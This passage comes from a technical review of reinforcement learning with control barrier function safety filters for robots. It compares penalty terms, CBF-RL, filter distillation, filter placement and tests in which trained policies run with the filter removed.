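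But a neural network may not be able to represent that ideal policy, and exploration gets in the way as well. Suppose the task reward is minus half the squared distance from a peak at $u_1=3$, the cap is at 1, and the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. Training chooses the mean, and the robot uses the mean without noise at deployment. With a squared penalty, the best mean depends on the weight:

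| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Best mean during training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 13 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.90 |

A small penalty weight leaves the policy over the limit, because a higher mean moves more of the noisy samples up to the cap. A large weight makes the policy slower than necessary, because it is penalized for the samples that land outside the limit. The right weight depends on the slope of the reward and the amount of noise, and both can change during training.

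Markgraf and colleagues say that a penalty changes the optimization goal, and this example shows how it can do so even though the ideal policy would incur no penalty. Large penalty weights made the policy much worse in their pendulum experiment, and the largest of the four weights gave the lowest return in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' quadrotor experiment.

### Charging for the violation that the filter prevented

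The size of a correction can also be a poor measure of danger. A correction of one newton changes the acceleration of a one-kilogram robot ten times as much as that of a ten-kilogram robot. Sun and colleagues therefore charge for the effect of the raw action instead of its distance from the safe one. Their safety index $\phi$ is positive when the system is unsafe, and $f(x,u)$ is the next state. The "imaginary cost" is

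$$\Delta\phi=\phi\big(f(x,u)\big)-\phi\big(f(x,\bar u)\big).$$

The robot executes only $\bar u$. A simulator supplies the other term by computing where $u$ would have led, so the learner gets an estimate of the danger without exposing the robot to it. The simulator can be a black box and is needed only during training.

Sun and colleagues require the expected maximum of this cost over an episode to be at most zero, instead of subtracting the cost from the reward, so they don't have to choose a penalty weight. To handle a maximum with methods built for sums, they record only increases over the highest cost so far. Costs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.2, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 0.5.

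Sun and colleagues prove that, from a safe starting state, a policy has no imaginary cost in the filtered environment if and only if it has no violations in the unfiltered one. If no proposed action ever needs correcting, the filter never acts, so removing it changes nothing. This requires deterministic dynamics and a cost of exactly zero along the whole path. Training achieves zero cost only approximately and in expectation, and after the first small violation the filtered and unfiltered paths can diverge. Sun and colleagues leave that case to future work.

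In their one direct comparison, with a point robot and four hazards, the imaginary cost led to fewer violations than a cost based on the size of the correction. This suggests that the extra simulator step is worthwhile, at least when the simulator is accurate. But the simulation covers only one step, so the policy still gets no practice in the state the unsafe action would have reached, and the second gap remains.

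### CBF-RL

Yang and colleagues argue that filtering and penalties each fix the other's main weakness. A policy trained with only a filter may never learn the constraint, while using only a penalty leaves the robot free to crash during training and makes the result depend heavily on the penalty's weight. Their method, CBF-RL, uses both during training and removes the filter afterwards.

The filter is the closed formula for projection onto a single barrier constraint $a^\top u\ge b$, and the reward gains the term

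$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min(a^\top u-b,\;0)+\Big(e^{-\|u-\bar u\|^2/\sigma^2}-1\Big).$$

The first part is zero if the raw action meets the barrier condition and is otherwise the negative of the shortfall. The second part depends on the correction and never falls below $-1$. The learner is PPO, which does not require the filter's derivative.

The robot at $(-1.5,0)$ proposes $(2,1)$ and executes $(0.5,1)$, so the shortfall and the correction are both 1.5. With $\sigma=0.5$, as in the navigation experiment of Yang and colleagues, the two parts are $-1.5$ and almost exactly $-1$. For a milder proposal of $(0.6,1)$, the two parts are $-0.1$ and about $-0.04$.

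For one constraint with a normal of length 1, the shortfall always equals the correction, so the two parts differ only in shape. The first part has a constant slope. The second part is steepest at a correction of about 0.35 and nearly flat at 1.5, so it adds pressure mainly on moderate violations. Yang and colleagues say that the lower limit on the second part prevents instability, but the first part has no such limit.

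In the navigation task, the whole term is multiplied by 100, so proposing $(2,1)$ reduces the reward by about 250 in a single step. Moving towards the goal adds at most 20 per step, and hitting an obstacle subtracts 1. The filter prevents collisions during training, so the collision penalty hardly matters and $r_{\text{cbf}}$ is the main source of information about the obstacles.

The filter also greatly reduces the incentive that the penalty must outweigh. In the robot-arm experiment of Pham and colleagues, a small collision penalty failed because the arm earned more reward by rushing to the target. In CBF-RL, the robot gains nothing by trying to move faster than the filter allows. Most of the navigation policies trained with both the filter and the penalty still reached their goals without the filter, which was not true of policies trained with the filter alone.

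The same design extends to a humanoid robot through simplified models. For climbing stairs, the barrier is the distance from the swinging foot to a vertical plane at the next riser, and the reward penalizes the foot for approaching that plane too fast. During training, the critic also receives a map of the terrain's height, which the policy does not get. On the real robot, the policy climbs using measurements of the robot's joints and motion. The barrier term can therefore use information that the robot will not have after training.

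A strong barrier reward may discourage useful behaviour in a crowded space. Gadipudi and colleagues adapted CBF-RL, a competing method, to three robots that had to cross an area with four obstacles. The robots reached at most 13% of their goals even with the filter on, which Gadipudi and colleagues attribute to the barrier reward because every route passes close to something. They tested only their own version of CBF-RL and chose its weight from three values using one random seed, so a better-tuned version might do better.

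### Filter distillation

A penalty measures how bad the policy's proposed action was, but the policy still has to find a better one by trial and error. The safety filter already has a better action, which the policy could learn from directly. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) applies this idea to imitation learning by treating a safety filter as a second teacher alongside the expert. Gadipudi and colleagues extend it to reinforcement learning and to states that the robots never visit.

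The robots are trained as a team with one joint filter that has full information, and a buffer records both the raw and the executed action for each transition. When deployed, the robots have no filter and don't communicate, and in the main version each senses only its surroundings.

**Learn values only from executed actions.** Many critics are trained by asking for the value of an action that the current policy would choose next. In filtered training that action may be unsafe, and its value is then unreliable. Gadipudi and colleagues use implicit Q-learning, a method designed for learning from fixed datasets, which evaluates only actions in the buffer. A critic $Q(o,\bar u)$ learns the value of an executed action given the observations $o$, and a second network $V(o)$ learns what a good action is worth there. The loss for $V$ is

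$$\big|\tau-\mathbf 1[z<0]\big|\,z^2,\qquad z=Q(o,\bar u)-V(o),$$

with $\tau=0.7$. Underestimates therefore count more than overestimates. If the buffer contains two equally common actions worth 0 and 1, $V$ settles at 0.7 instead of the average of 0.5.

The policy then learns to reproduce the executed actions, with a weight proportional to $e^{3A}$, where $A=Q-V$ is the advantage. In the example, the better action gets about 20 times the weight of the worse one. If a robot proposed $(3,2)$ and executed $(1,2)$, the target is $(1,2)$, which pulls $u_1$ back from 3 toward 1. The filter's Jacobian removes the gradient in this direction. Transitions in which the filter acted get up to six times the weight.

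To supply the missing states, the program also assembles 256 states at every update. In about 40% of them, robots are within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and heading towards it. Another 30% come from the buffer, and the rest are buffer states with random changes to positions and, where relevant, velocities. No robot has to enter these states, so creating them is safe even on real hardware.

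A simple reference controller proposes an action in each made-up state, the filter corrects it, and the corrected action becomes the label. The controller heads for the goal but adds a sidestep near obstacles. Suppose the robot is at $(-1.5,0)$ with a speed of 2 and a goal directly behind the obstacle. With the sidestep, the controller proposes about $(1.79,0.89)$, and a filter with a barrier gain of 1 changes this to $(0.5,0.89)$. Without the sidestep, the label would be $(0.5,0)$, and the policy would learn to creep up to the obstacle and stop.

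The distillation loss trains the policy to imitate the labels by minimizing the average squared difference between its action and the label. Training treats the label as a constant, so no gradient passes through the filter, and the filter's kinks and lost directions don't matter. If the reference controller's action is already safe, the policy learns to copy it, even if it is far from the boundary of the safe action set.

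The full objective combines the distillation loss with weighted imitation of executed actions, a small exploration term, and a penalty on barrier violations in the made-up states. Distillation alone gives the policy no reward signal, so the policy can only copy the corrected reference controller. The weights again have to be chosen. When Gadipudi and colleagues cut the distillation weight from 50 to 10, the share of goals reached rose from 93.4% to 97.9%, but the policy became less safe in larger teams.

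### From the loss to a collision probability

The advantage of imitating the filter is that the imitation error limits how unsafe the policy can be. Let $\pi(x)$ be the team's joint action and $y(x)$ the label. The violation of a constraint is

$$\nu(x)=\max\big(b-a^\top\pi(x),\;0\big).$$

If the label satisfies the constraint, then

$$b-a^\top\pi=(b-a^\top y)+a^\top(y-\pi)\;\le\;\|a\|\,\|\pi-y\|,$$

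so the violation is at most $\|a\|$ times the distance to the label. For an obstacle or a wall $\|a\|=1$, and for a pair of robots it is $\sqrt2$. If the label itself breaks the constraint, its own violation is added to the bound.

The next step limits how far $h$ can fall. For robots whose velocities the policy commands directly, one time step of length $\Delta t$ gives

$$h_{t+1}\ge(1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h_t-\Delta t\,\nu_t,$$

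where $\alpha$ is the barrier gain again and $\alpha\Delta t$ is less than 1. This holds exactly in discrete time, because distance is a convex function and a straight step can never reduce it by more than its gradient predicts.

Suppose the violation is never more than 0.1 and the gain is 1. If a robot starts at $h=0$ and takes steps of 0.05 seconds, $h$ can fall to $-0.005$ after one step and about $-0.064$ after twenty, but never below $-0.1$. In general, the lower limit is $-\bar\nu/\alpha$, where $\bar\nu$ is the largest violation. The errors don't accumulate, because the barrier condition becomes stricter as $h$ falls. At $h=-0.1$ it requires the robot to retreat at a speed of 0.1, so a policy that misses this speed by 0.1 stands still.

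Falling below zero does not necessarily mean a collision, because the filter keeps a margin $\rho$ around each object. There is no contact as long as every violation stays below $\alpha\rho$. In the experiments, the gain $\alpha$ is 3 and the margin around obstacles is 0.075 metres, so the policy can violate the constraint by up to 0.225 metres per second without hitting an obstacle.

Training doesn't guarantee that every violation is small, though. It makes the average small over the states that the program sampled, and the deployed robots will encounter a different mix. Gadipudi and colleagues bridge this difference with a coverage assumption: for some constant $C$, no set of states is more than $C$ times as common in deployment as in the distillation data. Then, at any step,

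$$\Pr(h_t<-\rho)\;\le\;\frac{C\;\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2},$$

where the average is over the distillation states. If a situation makes up 1% of those states and 8% of deployment, $C$ is at least 8. If it never occurs in the distillation data but does occur in deployment, no finite $C$ exists and the guarantee disappears.

So the argument depends mostly on the coverage assumption. Gadipudi and colleagues say that training determines every term in the bound, but $C$ also depends on where the finished policy goes. They measured a weaker version of the assumption, which compares only the average squared violations and is enough for the proof. On the training scenes, the constant was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls and up to 8 for pairs of robots. To get these numbers, they had to run the policies without a filter, which is fine in a simulator but not on a machine that must never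 crash.

The bound is also loose. In one setting with five robots, the root-mean-square violation was about 0.05 metres per second. With $C=1$, the formula gives a collision probability of up to 4.9% per step for an obstacle. Adding this up over an episode of 1,000 steps gives no useful limit, although fewer than 1% of the test episodes had a collision. Using the training loss instead of the measured violation raises the single-step bound to about 4.7, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

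An audit of 75 trained policies provides more useful evidence. Every inequality held, as it should if the proofs and the code are right. More importantly, distillation loss and collision rate had a rank correlation of 0.86 among the 21 policies that commanded velocities directly, so the loss is a good warning sign even when the formal bound is uninformative. Some of these 21 policies came from other methods and had very high losses, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be among well-trained policies.

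Partial observation adds an error that more training can't remove, because the joint filter's label for one robot depends on what its neighbour is about to do, which the robot may not be able to see. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore split each pair's constraint in half. If each robot violates its own half by less than $\tfrac12\alpha\rho$, the two can't collide, so neither has to match the label exactly.

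The collision bound covers only robots that can change velocity instantly. For robots that command acceleration, the first inequality still holds, but the limit on $h$ needs extra assumptions about the path and has an error that grows with the time step. In a difficult simulated approach, this error used up 0.08 to 0.10 metres of a 0.10-metre margin. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on tests for these robots, which include all the drones they flew.

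### Copying the filter's mistakes

A policy that imitates a filter also learns the filter's errors. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a camera-based filter on the outputs of a barrier filter that has access to the exact state. At two moments in one simulated scene, the copy started to intervene at almost the same actions as the original. Two moments are not much evidence, and the student is a filter rather than a policy, but a copy this faithful would also reproduce a misplaced boundary.

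A filter that prevents every collision can still be a poor teacher. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that adding a barrier filter to a stable controller can make the system circle endlessly or come to rest in the wrong place. The robot that stops in front of its obstacle is an example. The sidestep in the reference controller is meant to prevent this, but on the hardest scenes only 95% of robots reached their goals with the filter, and 93.2% with distillation alone. The rate rose to 97.9% with a lower distillation weight, which suggests that the reward can make up for some of the shortfall.

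It may be better to improve the teacher first. For linear systems with linear controllers, Chen and colleagues tune the controller and parts of the filter together, judging the result on simulated paths. In their obstacle-avoidance experiments, this removed resting points where the system had got stuck, and the system stayed safe.

Some made-up states have no safe action to copy. If a robot is moving too fast to stop before an obstacle, the filter returns an action that violates the constraint as little as possible. For robots controlled through acceleration, the average violation on the made-up states was about the same for every distilled policy, however low its loss, because the labels themselves violated the constraint.

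A wrong barrier function is worse, because nothing in the training signal reveals the error. With the previous section's barrier, which ignored the acceleration limit, a penalty would be zero for the actions that made the system unsafe. A policy that copied that barrier's filter perfectly would have zero distillation loss and be just as unsafe.

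## Which placement of the filter trains better policies

Both placements lose the gradient across an active constraint, one through the filter's Jacobian and the other through a flat critic. Markgraf and colleagues give the fullest comparison of these two ways of losing the gradient in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (March 2026).

### One objective, two gradient estimates

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both placements have the same best return. A policy network with parameters $\theta$ produces the same executed actions under both placements, so it earns the same return. A learner with the filter in the environment can also match any safe policy, because it can propose the safe action itself, which the filter leaves unchanged. Both learners therefore maximize the same function of $\theta$ and can differ only in how they estimate its gradient.

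For sampled policies with a state-value critic, even the estimates are the same. The learner scores an action with a weighted sum of terms of the form

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\,v(x_{t+1})-v(x_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. No action appears in this formula, and both placements multiply the score by the gradient of the raw action's log-probability. With the same starting parameters and the same random draws, the first update is identical, and so is every later one. The proof leaves out PPO, but the argument seems to carry over, because PPO also uses only state values and raw-action probabilities. If so, the choice of placement makes no difference for many recent systems, such as the competing four-legged robots of Wu and colleagues, which trained with a version of PPO.

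For deterministic policies, which need a critic that takes the action as an input, the estimates differ. Suppose the cap is $u_1\le1$, the reward peaks at $(0,0)$, and the learned critic smooths the kink at the boundary as if by averaging over a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. The critic's slope in $u_1$ is then about $-0.15$ at $u_1=1.1$, which pulls the raw action back towards the safe action set, and practically zero at 1.5. The filter's Jacobian makes the slope exactly zero at both points. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected the lost direction to do more harm when the filter is inside the policy. But a badly fitted critic could just as well slope the wrong way, so their expectation had to be tested by experiment.

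### The experiments

The experiments used two learning algorithms, twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). TD3 trains a deterministic policy with two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. A2C trains a stochastic policy with a state-value critic. Each version had seven training runs, and each trained policy was tested with ten random seeds.

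In two of the four tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor in place, the safe region surrounds the resting point, so the best action is usually safe. In the third, a navigation task, an obstacle always lies between a point robot and its goal, and the best safe action is usually on the boundary of the safe action set. In the fourth, the household energy task of Walter and colleagues, the limits sometimes conflict with saving money on electricity.

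They also tested three repairs. For the filter in the environment, they used a penalty on the squared correction. For the filter in the policy, they tried the distance loss and a penalty critic. They tested each repair with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives TD3's mean returns (higher is better), with the best weight for each repair in brackets.

| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
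|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 (0.1) | −10.5 | −8.1 (0.1) | −7.5 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 (2) | −66.3 | −49.3 (2) | −44.3 (2) |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 (0.1) | −26.5 | −13.6 (1) | −12.6 (2) |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 (0.5) | −51.3 | −26.1 (0.5) | −31.0 (0.5) |

Without repairs, placing the filter in the environment was clearly better on all three tasks other than the pendulum. On those tasks, several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. Every run with the filter in the environment did.

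On the quadrotor, the filter intervened about 200 times per test episode when it was part of the policy and 194 times when it was part of the environment, apparently at almost every step in both cases. Both policies therefore nearly always proposed actions outside the safe set, but the one trained with the filter in the environment still earned more reward. This fits the idea that its critic kept some useful slope outside that set.

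The filter in the policy did much better with repairs. Both repairs raised its best return on all four tasks, while the penalty in the environment lowered the return on the pendulum and energy tasks at every weight. On each task, at least one of the two repairs was better than the penalty or not significantly different from it, but with seven training runs, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that they are equally good. The comparison also favours the filter in the policy, because it uses the better of two repairs, each tried at four weights.

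A fairer check uses one repair and one weight for all tasks. The distance loss with a weight of 1 gave returns of $-8.3$, $-50.0$, $-13.6$ and $-28.2$, in the order of the table. These returns are about equal to those of the unrepaired environment version on the quadrotor and better on the other three tasks. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on tuning the weight separately for each task, although choosing this weight also relied on seeing the results.

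### What the penalty critic adds

The penalty critic is the second critic from the previous section, which predicts future penalties from the raw action. It trains towards the target

$$y=w\,\|u-\bar u\|^2+\gamma\,q^{\text{pen}}(x',u'),$$

where $w$ is the weight, and $x'$ and $u'$ are the next state and the next raw action. The policy gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x)\,\nabla_u\Phi(x,u)\,\nabla_{\bar u}\,q(x,\bar u)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x)\,\nabla_u\,q^{\text{pen}}(x,u)\big].$$

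In the single-state test described earlier, the second term carried the action past the boundary, where the distance loss stopped.

With plain gradient descent, a perfect penalty critic wouldn't push the action across the boundary. Outside the safe action set, future penalties depend only on the executed action, so they too are flat in the direction of the boundary. Only the current penalty has a slope in that direction, and it has the same slope as the distance loss, which shrinks to zero at the boundary. The extra push probably comes from the network's rounding. With the rounding assumed above and a weight of 1, the penalty critic still has a slope of about 0.08 at the boundary. Starting from a raw $u_1$ of 3 with a step size of 0.1, the action crosses on the 21st update, when the distance loss would have left it about 0.02 outside. If the reward peaks at $(0,0)$, the full reward gradient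 then moves the action the rest of the way to the peak. Future penalties also have a slope inside the set, since some safe actions lead to states where later proposals need less correction.

If the reward peaks at $(3,0)$ instead, crossing the boundary gains nothing. The reward pushes $u_1$ outward with a slope of about 2 just inside the boundary, and either repair pulls it back in just outside, so both repairs keep the raw action close to 1.

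The penalty critic can even be a disadvantage here, because it also penalizes later corrections on a good path that passes close to an obstacle. With a discount factor of 0.99, a correction repeated at every step adds up to a hundred times the penalty for a single step. This may be why the weight mattered more for the penalty critic on the navigation task. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 lowered the return from $-31.0$ to $-42.0$ with the penalty critic, but only from $-26.1$ to $-28.9$ with the distance loss.

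Markgraf and colleagues conclude that the penalty critic is better when safety and the task agree, and that the distance loss is more efficient when the best safe action is on the boundary. The quadrotor results support the claim about the penalty critic. At a weight of 2, the filter still intervened 193 times per episode with the distance loss, compared with 135 with the penalty critic, so only the penalty critic kept the policy inside the safe set for a substantial part of the time. The pendulum and energy tasks show no consistent difference. The claim about the distance loss rests only on the navigation task, where the two methods differed by 5 points and the standard deviations were close to 20.

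### Sampled policies can get stuck too

A2C without repairs had identical returns under both placements, as the proof requires, but those returns weren't always good. On the pendulum, A2C averaged $-177$, far below TD3's $-11.5$, and the filter intervened 170 times per episode. Sampling avoids the Jacobian but helps only if enough of the samples are safe.

The best penalty weight raised this return to $-24.6$, and the distance loss, applied to the policy's mean action, raised it to $-7.1$. Markgraf and colleagues write that penalties usually beat the distance loss for A2C. That was true on the quadrotor ($-50.3$ compared with $-58.6$), but on the pendulum the distance loss did much better. On the energy task, their appendix lists the same distance-loss results for A2C as for TD3, probably because of a copying error, so that comparison is missing.

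On the navigation task, every repair made A2C worse. With a penalty weight of 1, the return fell from $-19.5$ to $-50.2$, and the average number of interventions rose from 57 to 100 per episode despite the penalty on corrections. A squared penalty is very small for small corrections, so the policy may have replaced some large corrections with many tiny ones.

### Larger robots and a stalled cart

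These tasks have at most two control inputs, so one active constraint removes at least half of the directions in which the policy can learn. A robot with many joints may lose a much smaller share.

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) tested TD3 on simulated robots with up to six joints, using ten training runs per method. Both placements were possible on eight tasks, five with a two-joint arm and three with running or hopping robots. Without penalties, the filter in the environment had the higher average on five tasks, but only two differences were more than twice their standard error, and both favoured the filter in the policy. With penalties, each placement had the higher average on four tasks, and no difference was clear. These results don't support the idea that the unrepaired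 filter in the policy is generally worse.

Lost directions are one possible explanation. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six joints, a single linear limit on power removes one of six directions. Kasaura and colleagues also restricted each coordinate of the raw action to its ordinary range before projecting, so raw actions could never be very far outside the safe set.

The filter in the policy was too slow to run with the usual number of samples per update (100 or 256) on the three larger robots, so the comparison of placements uses 16. The last column shows results for the filter in the environment with the usual number.

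| Robot | Environment | Policy | Environment, penalty | Policy, penalty | Environment, penalty, usual batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5,826 | 7,053 | 6,787 | 7,306 | 8,475 |
| Hopper | 3,193 | 3,154 | 3,247 | 3,290 | 3,295 |
| Walker | 3,409 | 2,837 | 3,767 | 3,292 | 4,898 |

On the half-cheetah, placing the filter in the policy worked better when batch sizes were equal, but placing it in the environment made larger batches practical and worked better with them. Leaving the filter in the environment also allowed soft actor-critic, which needs the probability density of the executed action if the filter is in the policy. With a penalty, soft actor-critic scored 9,973 on the half-cheetah.

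Mixing the placements can be much worse than either. Some earlier work trained the critic on executed actions but updated the policy with the critic's slope at the raw action. The critic never trains on unsafe actions, so its slope at an unsafe raw action is a guess. On the arm with a tight torque limit, this mix scored $-4.7$, compared with 17.8 for the filter in the environment.

The method in *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) also trains the critic on executed actions but avoids both kinds of loss. It finds the safe action $c$ that lies furthest in the direction of the critic's gradient at the executed action, takes a small step from the executed action towards $c$, and trains the policy to output the result. Suppose the raw action is $(3,2)$, the reward peaks at $(0,0)$, and the safe actions are those with $u_1$ between $-4$ and 1 and $u_2$ between $-4$ and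 4. The executed action is then $(1,2)$ and $c=(-4,-4)$, so a step of one tenth gives the target $(0.5,1.4)$, which is inside the safe action set. Lin and colleagues report large improvements over earlier methods. In the later benchmark, their method was the best form of TD3 on most of the arm tasks but scored 6,213 on the half-cheetah, compared with 8,255 for the unpenalized filter in the environment.

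Training can also fail completely when the filter is in the environment. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft actor-critic to balance a pole on a cart. Four of ten runs never learned, with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one stalled run, the filter turned 55% of the range of possible forces into a single force, and the critic's value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

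This contradicts the conclusion of Markgraf and colleagues that a flat critic hinders learning only if it is perfect. A critic can be flat because it has learned the aliasing well or because it has learned nothing about actions. With a small penalty on corrections, weighted at 0.3, all four runs recovered. With a weight of 1, one of them recovered only partially. When Kushwaha and Biron kept the penalty but trained the critic on executed actions, one run in ten still stalled.

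### Equal steps and equal time

In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, training with the filter in the policy took 3.6 times as long on the navigation task, 6 times as long on the pendulum, and 12 times as long on the quadrotor and energy tasks. Much of this time goes to differentiating the projection. The critic's target also needs an executed action for the next state, so the learner has to solve a projection for every sample. The navigation filter takes the least time because it only checks whether an action lies in a known set, while the others check that every state the system could reach next, given the noise, stays in the safe region. The penalty critic adds almost no training time.

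The reported returns are measured after equal numbers of steps for each placement, which is the right comparison for a real robot, where each step is slow and wears out the machine. In a fast simulator, computing time is usually the limit. In the time one quadrotor run takes with gradients passed through the filter, an engineer could do about twelve runs with the filter in the environment, try several penalty weights, and keep the best policy.

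## What policies do when the filter is removed

All of those returns come from tests with the filter on. They show how well a policy and its filter work together, but not whether the policy has learned to propose safe actions. Turning the filter off tests this directly, because every proposal then reaches the robot.

### One robot among obstacles

Yang and colleagues ran this test on CBF-RL, their combination of a barrier filter and a penalty on unsafe proposals. A point robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall. The positions of the start, goal and obstacles were random. They trained four policies with PPO, one each with the filter, the penalty, both and neither, and tested them in 1,000 random environments.

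| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The two filtered policies were indistinguishable with the filter on, but once it was removed, the filter-only policy did worse than the policy trained with no safety measure. The unfiltered learner had hit obstacles during training and lost reward for it, while the filter-only learner could steer at them without losing reward.

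The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Training with the filter as well as the penalty raised success in tests without a filter by only 0.8 points, less than the standard error of about 1.2 points. Yang and colleagues give a single figure per method, so differences between training runs could be larger than that. When they added random noise to the robot's motion, with a standard deviation of a fifth of its top speed, the gap grew to 4.1 points (91.7% compared with 87.6%). On this task, the filter's main benefits were faster learning and a training run without collisions.

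Yang and colleagues say their policies internalize the constraint. This is fair for most of the environments, but the policy trained with both still failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it.

CBF-RL policies also ran without a filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot located obstacles with a camera and adjusted its speed to avoid them, even when its velocity command led straight into one. It climbed wooden steps 14 centimetres high and concrete stairs outdoors. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier terms, but got up and down with the CBF-RL policy.

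These tests show that the method can work on real hardware, but Yang and colleagues don't report success rates. They also didn't try a filter-only or penalty-only policy on the humanoid, so we can't tell which half of the method helped. The stair-climbing reward also included changes to foot clearance and a penalty on foot force, which may explain part of the difference.

### Three robots crossing paths

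Gadipudi and colleagues removed the filter from a harder task, in which three robots crossed an area with four obstacles. The robots controlled their acceleration and sensed only their surroundings. The table compares soft actor-critic (SAC) trained only on executed actions with distillation, which trains the policy on the filter's outputs in made-up states. Each row covers 300 episodes without a filter, in the same kind of scene as in training.

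| Training | Episodes with a collision | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 95.4% |
| Executed actions and distillation | 0% | 93.4% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% |

The SAC policy learned the task perfectly but hardly learned the constraint. Its root-mean-square violation of the barrier condition was 10.2 m/s², although the robots can accelerate at only 6 m/s² along each axis. The violation was 2.0 m/s² for the policy that learned from executed actions, and 0.06 m/s² with distillation added.

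A training log without collisions is no evidence that the policy is safe without the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy with one version of their full method and tested it with the filter removed every 10,000 steps. No collisions occurred during training, but early on the unfiltered policy collided in almost every episode. For robots controlled through acceleration, the collision rate took about 80,000 steps to fall below 20%, then settled near 5%.

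That version observed the whole scene. The version with local sensing did better, with no collisions in 1,800 episodes across three kinds of scene and two kinds of control. If the episodes were independent, the true collision rate would be below about 0.17% on average, or below 1% for any one combination of scene and control, with 95% confidence. The episodes are not fully independent, because each combination used only three trained policies.

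The robots that sensed only locally were safer, even though they had less information. In the most crowded scenes, the policies with full observation collided in 7% to 8% of episodes because they cut through narrow gaps where the locally sensing robots waited. But the two versions used different network designs, so the extra information may not explain the difference.

The last test used real quadrotors, three or five at a time, flying without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other.

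The record is a little weaker than it sounds, because the drones flew at roughly a fifth of the simulated speed and motion capture supplied their positions. The policy was also given an obstacle radius of 30 centimetres for buckets that measured 16. In four flights a drone entered this padded zone, which the simulator would have counted as a collision.

### Overvalued actions and missing states

Filtered training can leave a policy with wrong values for actions in familiar states, or with no experience of the states it will reach once the filter is gone.

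The point robot from the background section shows how the critic can learn a wrong value. Half a unit from the obstacle, the robot proposes $(2,1)$, the filter executes $(0.5,1)$ instead, and the critic attributes the resulting reward to $(2,1)$. Without the filter, $(2,1)$ would hit the obstacle in about 0.27 seconds. The robot has already been in this state many times, and more data collected with the filter on would only reinforce the wrong value.

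A safety filter also keeps some states out of the training data, a separate problem that momentum makes worse. The filter of Gadipudi and colleagues limits a robot's approach speed to roughly 2 metres per second for each metre between it and the safety margin, so a filtered robot half a metre away approaches at about 1 metre per second at most. Without the filter, a robot that brakes slightly late might be moving at 1.5 metres per second at that distance. It could still stop within 0.2 metres, but the training data contain hardly any states like this, so the policy has to extrapolate.

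The ablation suggests that wrong values caused most of the collisions. Learning from executed actions, which avoids those values, cut collisions from 98.3% to 8.0% of episodes. With distillation, which adds the missing states, collisions fell to zero.

However, the two remedies overlap. More than half of the distillation states come from the robots' own experience, so distillation also corrects the policy's actions in familiar states. This is probably why distillation worked just as well with SAC, whose critic still overvalues unsafe proposals.

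A penalty on corrections lowers the value of unsafe proposals but provides no data about states the robot never visits. The penalty was still enough for the point robot of Yang and colleagues, which controls its velocity directly and can stop instantly anywhere.

### Does CBF-RL work or not?

Gadipudi and colleagues also trained a version of CBF-RL themselves and tested it without the filter. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision and, in brackets, the share of goals reached, all for robots with local sensing. Their own method had no collisions in any of these cases.

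| Scene | Velocity control | Acceleration control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | 0% (99.3%) | 2.7% (99.0%) |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | 5.7% (37.7%) | 22.7% (99.3%) |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 4.7% (0%) | 44.0% (11.4%) |

These results contradict Yang and colleagues less than they seem to. CBF-RL works in the top left cell, which is closest to the original navigation test. Even with three robots, the collision rates under velocity control are lower than the 7.3% failure rate in the original test, although the robots reached few of their goals. The high collision rates appear when several robots have momentum, which Yang and colleagues never tested.

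The penalty's weight may explain the missed goals. In the version with several robots, moving towards the goal at full speed added roughly 0.2 to the reward per step, while the bounded part of the penalty alone could subtract 3. In the original task these figures were 20 and 100, so the penalty was about three times as heavy relative to progress in the version with several robots. Reaching a goal added at least 300, but only on arrival. Gadipudi and colleagues also chose the weight that gave the fewest collisions, which favours robots that hardly move, and they penalised both robots in a pair for the same violation.

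The learning algorithm also differs. Yang and colleagues used PPO, whose critic values only states. SAC trains the policy to choose actions that its critic rates highly, so overvaluing a proposal directly makes the policy more likely to produce it. An older experiment is evidence against this otherwise plausible explanation for the collisions.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 policies on a pendulum task and two spacecraft docking tasks, with ten random seeds per setting, and tested each policy with the filter on and off. They found that policies sometimes come to depend on the filter, more often with PPO than with SAC. But SAC struggled to learn docking at all, so its docking policies had little performance to lose when the filter was removed.

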